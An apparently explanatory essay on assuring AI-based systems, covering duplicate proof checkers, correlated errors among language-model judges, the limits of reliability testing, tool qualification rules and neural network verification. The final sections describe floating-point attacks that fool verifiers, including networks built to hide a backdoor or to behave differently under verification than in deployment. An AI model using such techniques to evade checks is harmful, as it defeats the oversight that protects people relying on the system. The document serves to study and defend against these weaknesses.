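| Stored comparisons | Caught both false proofs |
| Memory management | Unaffected |
| Failure to recognise a proposition | Accepted the false proof |

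Nanoda shared about one in ten of these faults. If that were typical, adding nanoda would make an undetected kernel bug about ten times less likely to matter. This is a substantial gain, but far smaller than multiplying two tiny error rates would suggest. The true share may be higher than one in ten, because a shared fault causes no disagreement between the checkers, so it is harder to notice.

Paulson's objection still has some force, because these false proofs came from people and AI systems that were looking for bugs. They show that nanoda can catch errors that the official kernel misses, but not that it has ever saved an ordinary user from a mistake. Even so, this protection matters more for a safety case that relies on AI-written proofs than for most others.

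### Language models that make the same mistakes

A proof checker has fixed rules that a second programmer can implement. But when one language model checks another's answers, both have learned from overlapping data, and nobody can compare their rules. Researchers can only measure how often both models get the same question wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using better models may therefore make a second opinion less independent, although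 they also make fewer mistakes.

Agreement was even stronger on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. Models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

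Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have matched it. People also disagree about some of these sentences, so part of the shared "error" may be reasonable disagreement with the majority.

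Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave the same 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. All the models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and some of these failures might reflect mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would count against every model at once.

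Choosing a checker from another company is the obvious remedy, and it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

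When the two rates are equal, this is another form of Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The earlier example, in which 1% of inputs are hard, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, partly by training simple classifiers on each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered more than their family.

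The formula applies to the robot's spoken commands. Suppose two judges each approve 10% of the unsafe responses. If their errors were independent, both would approve only 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both approve 4.2%, and with 0.26, 3.3%. The second judge is useful, since one judge alone misses 10%, but shared errors account for most of the unsafe responses that still get through.

A maker can detect some shared errors without human-labeled answers. Gorbett and colleagues give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the test could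 guarantee only that at least 11% were.

### Two arguments for one claim

A safety case can support the same claim with two different arguments, which engineers call legs. For example, the claim that the robot stops in time could rest on the braking proof and on test runs at a padded dummy. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood asked whether diversity could strengthen arguments as it was meant to strengthen software. Littlewood and Wright (2007) later compared a two-legged argument to a safety system with two components, either of which can prevent an accident alone, in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*. In one plausible example, adding a second leg reduced the doubt about the claim to a third of its previous level. They also found that a second leg could sometimes lower confidence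 in a claim even though all of that leg's evidence supported it.

This could happen with the robot. Suppose it appears to stop perfectly in every test, even on wet floors where the formula predicts a collision. Engineers should then suspect the recording. If the recording comes from the robot's own distance sensor, they also have reason to doubt the braking proof, because the braking logic relies on the same sensor.

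Shared assumptions also limit what two legs can achieve when all goes well. Suppose each leg has a 1% chance of failing to support the claim because one of its assumptions is false. If these failures are independent, the chance that both legs fail is 0.01%. Now suppose that half of each leg's 1% comes from the shared assumption that the hospital's floors are dry. Both legs then fail together at least 0.5% of the time, so the second leg at best halves the doubt. If nobody knows how the assumptions are related, the maker can't safely claim a figure below 1%, because the legs might always fail together.

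The maker would therefore gain more from a test on a wet floor, measured with an external camera, than from many more runs on a dry one. The safety case should list the assumptions behind each line of evidence side by side, so that a reviewer can see which assumptions are shared.

### Who can afford to check again

Producing several versions of a program used to be expensive, so mostly safety-critical industries did it. AI has made it much cheaper, and Lean now has many separately written checkers. A common set of tests helps their developers remove bugs, but it could also make the checkers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes this trade-off between the reliability of each version and the diversity among them. If every Lean checker passes the same tests, any remaining bugs are ones that those tests don't reveal.

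For most formal proofs, running another checker takes very little time or memory. On Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the checker nanoda took 16 minutes and 5.9 gigabytes of memory to check all of Lean's main mathematical library, while the official kernel took 33.7 minutes and 9.9 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop can have that much memory, and the braking proof for one robot should need far less.

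The largest AI-written proofs can be harder to check independently. Buzzard writes on Xena Project that he could compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only on a much larger machine, which the company lent him. That arrangement is reasonable for a theorem that other people can check later. A regulator should be more careful, because the company under review would control the computer used for the review. Renting a comparable machine from someone else would avoid this problem, but a small regulator or an outside critic may not be able to afford it.

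A check by a different method can be easy even when the original discovery was difficult. The Jacobian counterexample is an explicit map, so anyone can verify it in another proof assistant by entering the map and calculating, without translating the work that led to it. A proof of 13 million lines can't be checked this way, and moving it to a proof assistant with a different logic would be a major project. Developers who want outsiders to check their work can make this easier by looking from the start for results that come with a short certificate.

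## How much testing can show, and how regulators grade evidence from tools

A maker can test a finished system by running it many times and counting the failures. This doesn't require understanding what happens inside the system, so it can be used on opaque computation. Testing works for some of the robot's claims, but it can't establish the very low failure rates that aviation and nuclear power require.

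### How many tests a claim needs

The robot's maker claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its responses to spoken commands are unsafe. Let p be that limit, 0.001. A robot that fails at exactly this rate handles one command safely with probability 1 − p, and n independent commands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker wants so bad a robot to be unlikely to pass. For a confidence level C, this means (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

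n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence, the maker needs 2,995 commands without an unsafe response. For a small failure rate p, the number is close to 3/p. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number only to 4,603, but lowering the claimed failure rate to 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence increases it to about 30,000.

The maker's log of 10,000 responses is more than long enough. With no unsafe responses, it would support a claimed failure rate below about 1 in 3,300. It could contain up to four unsafe responses and still support the original claim, because a robot that fails once in 1,000 commands would do that well only about 3% of the time. With five, that chance rises to about 7%, which is too high for 95% confidence. These figures assume that the language model graded every response correctly.

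The same formula gives discouraging results for systems that run continuously:

| Claimed failure rate | Running time without failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 125 days |
| 1 in a million hours | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 340,000 years |

The last row is roughly the aviation requirement for failures that could bring down an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the requirement is reasonable. Meeting it still leaves about a 1 in 10 chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a shorter testing time of 115,000 years because they require only an even chance that the next billion hours will be failure-free.

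### What the formula assumes

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) defines 95% confidence to mean that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the claim is true. Suppose that 100 companies each build a hospital robot. Ten of the robots never fail, and the other 90 are faulty, failing on average once in 1,000 commands. Each robot is tested 2,995 times, which is enough for 95% confidence if it never fails. All ten good robots pass, along with four or five of the faulty ones, so nearly a third of the robots that pass are faulty.

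The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from real use in the right proportions, and that the system doesn't change. If 50 people each give the same command 200 times, the 10,000 log entries contain far less information than 10,000 unrelated commands would. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that even small departures from independence can change a reliability estimate significantly.

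A failure rate describes a system in a particular environment, so tests in a quiet ward are weak evidence of how often the system would fail in a crowded emergency department. Strictly speaking, testing also starts over after a software update. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system.

A log may record too little even if the tests are good. A safety monitor in a self-driving car can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should, and these mistakes have very different consequences. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a log which records mistakes without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. It can also be hard to tell whether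 the monitor made a mistake. Once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to simulate it, and the simulation may be wrong.

### Two warnings from 1993

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not feasibly measure how reliable such software is. They considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

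They also examined the popular shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. To reach an average of 289 time units between failures, its developers had to test it for 22 times that long, and to reach 1,054 they had to test it for about 70 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

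Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone who starts with no opinion about a program should conclude from a time t₀ without failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of getting through another period of the same length is therefore 1 in 2, and for a period ten times as long it is 1 in 11. A developer's track record also gives only limited assurance. If a method has produced n good systems in n attempts, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will be good. After ten successes, the chance that the next system will fail is still 1 in 12.

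Both papers concluded that no available method could show, before complex software went into use, that it met the most extreme reliability targets. People later cited Littlewood and Strigini as having proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) replied that they had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

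Emergency systems, which spend most of their time waiting, are much easier to test than flight controls. Butler and Finelli put the necessary testing time at over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. If the system had to act only once a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough to reach the same target. Cheaper computers have also made testing easier, but Littlewood and Strigini warned in 2011 that with enough simulated tests, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment is realistic and whether the program that marks each result as a pass or a failure is right.

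### What earlier evidence adds

Most assessors start with some opinion, and conservative Bayesian inference lets them use what they already know without assuming more. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out an early version, in which an expert can be confident in a claim without being certain of it.

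Suppose the engineers have good reason to be 90% confident that the robot practically never responds unsafely. They say nothing about the other 10%, so the method fills it in with the worst possibility. In this case, that is a robot which fails just over once in 1,000 commands. It misses the target, but of all the robots that miss it, this one is the most likely to pass the tests. If θ is the engineers' initial confidence, then after n safe responses the probability that the robot meets the target is at least

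θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

When θ is 90%, this reaches 95% after 747 tests, compared with 2,995 under the classical method. When θ is 10%, it takes about 5,140 tests.

Zhao and colleagues similarly calculated how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. The classical answer is 275 million. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human would need only 69 million, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million. No number of miles could show that the car was more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor had no earlier evidence for anything beyond that.

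The method can also account for software updates. Suppose the old version of the car has driven its 69 million miles and the engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is partly because the strong initial confidence applied to the old version, and for the new version the engineers have only a comparison with the old one. A company that updates its model every few weeks would find it very hard to finish this testing before the next update.

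The word "conservative" can also mislead, because the worst case depends on the question, as Salako and Muhammad stress in their 2025 paper. An assumption that is pessimistic about the failure rate may be optimistic about the chance of getting through next year without a failure, so an assessor can't use one pessimistic assumption for every question.

### Why regulators look inside

In conventional engineering, the initial 90% comes mostly from studying the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers check that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that nothing else in the code can do harm. If these checks justify 95% confidence that the system contains no faults, then after n hours without failure, another 10n hours without failure are likely. Testing alone would give only even odds of another n hours without failure.

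Littlewood and Strigini objected to how aviation applied this idea. They said that DO-178B, the standard then in force, required a very low failure rate but accepted some weaker evidence because nobody could prove that rate. They disagreed with people who took the argument as a defence of the standard on the grounds that nothing better was possible. In 2011 they complained that the industry still didn't collect the data that would settle the matter, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

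Other industries have the same difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

### Why machine learning makes this harder

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that machine learning removes the insight on which this approach depends. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

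1. The most critical systems need failure rates that testing can't demonstrate.
2. Engineers therefore need strong confidence in the design before testing starts, and they get it by understanding why the system will behave safely in all circumstances.
3. A neural network learns its behaviour from a limited set of examples, and nobody understands the result well enough to say what it will do in all circumstances.
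4. So a safety case for a critical system should depend as little as possible on its learned parts.

The argument is strong where its first step applies. It is weak against the claim about spoken commands, because a few thousand tests can support a limit of 1 in 1,000 whether or not anyone understands the model. It is strong for the network that estimates distances, which the robot's brakes depend on during every delivery. If a hospital will accept only one collision in a million deliveries, the maker would need about 3 million deliveries without a collision to show by testing alone that the robot meets that limit.

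Bloomfield and Rushby propose putting a simpler, conventional system, which they call a guard, around the learned one. For example, an AI system can fly a drone, with ordinary navigation software taking over if the drone leaves a permitted block of airspace. The safety case then rests mainly on the guard, which engineers can study in the usual way.

However, the guard needs accurate information about its surroundings, and providing that information is often the task that required machine learning in the first place. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would have had the same problem.

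The robot's maker is in a better position because it could fit a laser scanner that stops the robot whenever anything comes within 0.9 metres, without identifying it. The robot would also stop for curtains and half-open doors, and a scanner at ankle height might miss the edge of a table. But the safety case would no longer depend on the distance network alone. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the job so that a simple guard is enough, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

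Another reply is that engineers can study how a model learned, even if they can't read the result. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, present a method called AMLAS, which has six stages:

1. Define what the learned component does in the wider system and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
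3. Show that the data for training and testing are suitable.
4. Justify the way the developers trained the model.
5. Test the model on inputs it did not meet in training.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once it is part of the real system.

Each stage produces evidence and a standard pattern of argument. The evidence and arguments together form a safety case for the component. In the method's worked example, a car that has to recognise road signs might miss a stop sign, confuse a 30 limit with a 60 limit, or recognise a sign correctly but apply it to the wrong road. Each mistake leads to different requirements. If testing reveals a weakness, the developers go back and collect more data.

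AMLAS would probably have caught many careless mistakes, and it gives a reviewer much more to examine than a test score. But most of this evidence concerns the process and the examples. It doesn't explain why the model should be right about an input unlike those examples, so it justifies less initial confidence than a design that engineers understand. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) notes that the industry has not agreed on which methods are sufficient. It also describes a project that produced a convincing case, largely because the task and the learning technique were unusually simple.

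A third source of evidence is experience in use, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe building up gradually through "bootstrapping". A manufacturer with strong initial confidence might test a system for 10,000 hours, enough to expect 100,000 hours without failure, and then release only as many copies as will together run for 100,000 hours in the first year. If the year goes well, the manufacturer has evidence to support a larger release in the second. It can also watch for early signs of trouble, such as cars passing within a metre of pedestrians more often than the safety case predicts.

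The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, though he accepts it when there is good reason for confidence at the start. He also points out that bootstrapping exposes the earliest users to more risk. With learned systems there is less reason for confidence at the start, and frequent updates keep changing the system that the experience describes. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating failure rates separately for different driving situations, but still describes demonstrating safety from mileage alone as infeasible.

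### How aviation grades a tool

Engineers also rely on tools whose workings they can't follow, such as compilers and program analysers. Regulated industries use tool qualification to decide how far they may rely on a tool's output without checking it further. In aviation, a qualified tool must provide at least as much confidence as the work it replaces, according to the passage of DO-178C quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. DO-178C's companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool.

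The grade depends on what the tool could do wrong and how much harm the aircraft's software could cause. The grades are called tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the most demanding. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, publishes a version of the grading table.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
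| Miss an error, when its output also justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose an aircraft company uses the same kind of proof checker as the robot's maker, on level A software that controls an aircraft's brakes. It would go through these questions:

- Does the company use the checker's verdict to meet one of the objectives of DO-178C? If the engineers use it only to look for bugs and then do all the usual work anyway, it needs no qualification.
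- Could the checker insert an error? No, because nothing it produces goes into the aircraft. It could only miss an error by accepting a bad proof.
- Does anyone verify its output independently? If so, it may need no qualification.
- Does its verdict also justify dropping other work? If the proof replaces only the review that the checker automates, the grade is TQL-5. If the company also cancels some of its tests because of the proof, the grade is TQL-4.

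A compiler for the same software falls in the top row and would need TQL-1, because a faulty compiler could put an error into the aircraft. But *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, an informational paper on aviation tools, explains that such a tool needs no qualification if people verify all of its output without relying on the tool.

This exemption is important for AI. A language model that writes flight software could hardly qualify at TQL-1, which calls for a development process about as strict as the one for the aircraft's most critical software. But the model doesn't have to qualify if an independent check covers all of its output. Similarly, instead of qualifying a SAT solver, a company can qualify the short program that checks the solver's certificates. Aviation's rules therefore already allow opaque tools, as long as something more transparent checks their output. A second language model would be a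 poor checker, since it might share many of the first one's mistakes.

Companies can use DO-330 outside aviation, but AdaCore, another tool vendor, points out that each industry must first set its own criteria for grading tools. Even in aviation, the standards are not law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as one acceptable way to satisfy the regulations, though a company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

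### How the car industry grades the same tool

Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, carmakers assess a tool by impact and detection. A carmaker using the same proof checker would first ask whether a malfunction could introduce an error or let one through. A malfunction could let one through, so the carmaker would then ask how likely someone is to notice.

If the carmaker has high confidence that other measures would catch the mistake, the tool gets the lowest of three confidence levels and needs no qualification. With medium confidence it gets the middle level, and otherwise the highest. The higher the level, the more the carmaker has to do to justify relying on the tool. For less dangerous systems, a good record in earlier projects or an assessment of how the vendor developed the tool may be enough. For the most dangerous ones, the standard's preferred methods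 are testing the tool or choosing one that the vendor developed to a safety standard.

The automotive approach gives credit for a second checker more directly than aviation's does, but it relies on the carmaker to judge how likely errors are to be detected. Before July 2026, an engineer could reasonably have claimed high confidence that nanoda would catch a mistake by Lean's official kernel. Both then accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A grade based on detection should therefore depend partly on whether an AI system searched for the proof.

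### Two demands at Sizewell B

While Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk, was being built, Britain's nuclear regulator had to decide how far to trust a program of around 100,000 lines. The reactor was the first in the country to use software in its main protection system, which shuts the reactor down if temperature, pressure or other measurements leave their safe range.

Littlewood and Strigini give the reliability target for the protection system as no more than one failure in 10 million demands. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 30 million simulated emergencies without a failure, or 57 years at one a minute. A separate hard-wired system could also shut the reactor down, so the designers did not leave the whole task to software. The target for a later British reactor design, the UK EPR, was a hundred times stricter.

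The regulator's approach to such software rests on two demands, which ONR still makes. The first is production excellence, which requires the developers to show that they followed good practice from the specification to the final tests, and to make up for any gaps. The second is independent confidence-building, in which people from outside the supplier examine the finished product, preferably with different methods. The safety case therefore has two lines of evidence, and a weakness in the developers' work need not affect the outside examination.

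At Sizewell B, the independent work included tests with simulated plant emergencies and an analysis of the source code with a tool called MALPAS. But the system runs compiled code, and if the compiler was faulty, the analysis might not have applied to that code. Engineers therefore took the program from the system's memory chips and translated its instructions into MALPAS's mathematical language. They translated the source code too, then used the tool to show that the two versions did the same thing.

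With this comparison, the safety case no longer depended on the compiler being correct. As in a certificate check, the engineers examined this particular output from the compiler rather than how the compiler worked in general. They had to trust MALPAS and the translations instead.

The robot's maker could meet parts of both demands for its distance network. AMLAS would help it show production excellence, and an outside team could apply a neural network verifier or test the network on images the maker has never seen. But the comparison of source and compiled code has no real equivalent. The maker can confirm that the weights in the robot are the ones it tested, but there is no readable program that specifies what those weights are supposed to do.

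### New rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025 and asked for comments by February 2026. The rules cover machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leave more autonomous systems for later. They build on what EASA calls learning assurance, in which developers must justify their data, training and testing much as developers of conventional software justify their requirements and code. EASA planned a second proposal to apply these general rules to particular parts of aviation.

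A committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been working on a more detailed method, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. The committee limited the first edition to models that finish learning before they enter service, which avoids the problem of a system changing while people rely on evidence about it.

The car industry already has such a document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It adapts two existing standards to AI (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun. The second problem is common with neural networks, which can give a wrong answer when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which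 ISO uses to issue guidance before a full international standard is ready.

Like AMLAS, these documents mostly call for evidence that developers have worked carefully. So does DO-178C, but software developed under it has flown safely for decades, and the new methods have no comparable record. Even if one of them had produced five safe systems in five attempts, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give a 1 in 7 chance that the sixth would be unsafe.

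## What a formal proof about a neural network establishes

The standards for machine learning mostly cover how developers trained and tested a network. A neural network verifier can also prove properties of the trained network itself. The robot's maker has such a proof for the network that estimates distances, but the proof covers less than a hospital might assume.

### From one input to every nearby input

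Verifiers usually try to prove that small changes to an input can't push the output out of a safe range. Let x be one input, such as a recorded sensor reading, and let ε limit how much noise may change each number in it. The property is

for every x′ within ε of x, f(x′) is in S,

where f is the network and S is the set of acceptable outputs. For the robot, S might contain every distance within 5 centimetres of the network's estimate for the original reading.

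There are far too many noisy readings to test one by one, so a verifier has to reason about all of them together. The simplest way is to work out the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network can take. Most networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Take a toy network that computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between 0.9 and 1.1:

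1. Since x is positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged, so each of the two terms lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. The lowest possible difference is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.
3. The highest is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2.

These interval bounds place y between −0.2 and 0.2, although y is always 0. The bounds are sound because they contain the true output, but loose because the method ignores that both terms come from the same x. If the safe range were −0.1 to 0.1, the verifier would fail to prove a true claim. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this type can make "stupid mistakes" when they overestimate too much, but that they work well in practice.

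More precise methods track how each number depends on the input. In the toy network, the verifier would record that both terms equal x, so their difference is 0.

### Splitting into cases

Splitting the input range also tightens the bounds. If the verifier treats 0.9 to 1.0 and 1.0 to 1.1 separately, it gets −0.1 to 0.1 for each half. This works for one input but not for a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, because halving the range of each number gives 2^3072 pieces.

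Verifiers for larger networks therefore often split the analysis into cases, according to whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative. One example is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. But if x is at least 0, the second term is 0 and y = x, and if x is at most 0, the first term is 0 and y = −x. In both cases y lies between 0 and 1, which is its exact range.

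A verifier is called complete if it can always settle the question this way, given enough time and exact arithmetic. This may take a long time because each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative can double the number of cases, and 50 of them could produce about 10^15 cases. Incomplete verifiers avoid this by sometimes answering "unknown".

The leading tools combine the two approaches. They first enclose each ReLU between straight lines and split only if the resulting bounds are too loose. In the last example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so y is at most 1 and no splitting is needed.

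### What verifiers can prove in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives verifiers the same problems and hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

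The oldest well-known test uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. When researchers first verified these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. The winning verification tool now completes many of them in about two seconds.

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties within the time limit, but some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties.

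Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method intended to make proofs possible. One classified 83.5% of its test photographs correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would stay correctly classified if every colour value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. When Kaulen trained the same design to tolerate changes four times as large, it classified 57% correctly, and the verifier could guarantee 35%. Across all six networks, about 5% of the 60,000 verification attempts were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

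The competition measures power better than soundness. A tool that reports that a property is false must supply a counterexample, which the organisers can run through the network, but a tool that reports a proof doesn't have to supply anything. The organisers therefore usually learn that a reported proof is wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, looks for violations by sampling, and its developer acknowledges that its "verified" answers are not sound. Even so, 204 of these answers counted as correct, and the organisers recorded only two wrong results of any kind.

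The verifier ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties in the vision transformer test. That result may be correct, but the score can't establish that it is. The test's designers had removed most of the cases with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. In 2023 another verifier, Marabou, also reported 100% on a vision transformer test, and its result later turned out to be unsound.

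### Ideal arithmetic and real arithmetic

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real programs round, so a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the program that the robot runs. In double precision, a standard format with about 16 significant digits, the numbers around 10^17 are 16 apart, so adding 1 to 10^17 has no effect and (10^17 + 1) − 10^17 gives 0 instead of 1.

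Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack on MIPVerify, a complete verifier:

1. They darkened an image until the verifier only just declared the network robust for it.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the classification.
3. They made further random changes, each smaller than a millionth of the brightness range, until the real program misclassified the image.

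The experiment used 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of running the network, which makes 320 cases. Of these, 82 produced a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. One fast method of calculation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

Jia and Rinard chose images that the verifier would only just accept, so their success rate is weak evidence about ordinary inputs. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports violations of certified limits around unaltered test images.

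CROWN, an incomplete verifier, has looser bounds, which happened to give it some protection against the attack. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images from one dataset but for none of the darkened ones, so the attack had no false claim to exploit. Jia and Rinard then designed a network specifically to mislead CROWN, and it worked against all five ways of running the verifier. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also built networks that exploit rounding, and showed how to use this to hide a backdoor from the verifier. A hospital that buys a network from an untrusted supplier should therefore not rely on such a verifier alone.

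Careful rounding helps but doesn't completely solve the problem. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact answer is always between them. The robot's program may still give an answer outside them, because it can add the same numbers in a different order. Slides from Continental (2026), a car-parts maker, illustrate this with the sum of 1, 1 and 2^53 in double precision:

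| Order | Program's result | Verifier's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

Suppose a verifier and a robot's processor both add 2^53, 1 and 1 in double precision. If the verifier adds the two ones first, it gets 2^53 + 2, but if the processor adds them last, each is lost to rounding and the robot gets 2^53, which is outside the verifier's bounds. An attacker can build a network that detects the order of addition and behaves differently on the verifier's computer and in the robot. Continental's researchers have written a verifier that allows for different orders, and say it is the only one that can bound these results.

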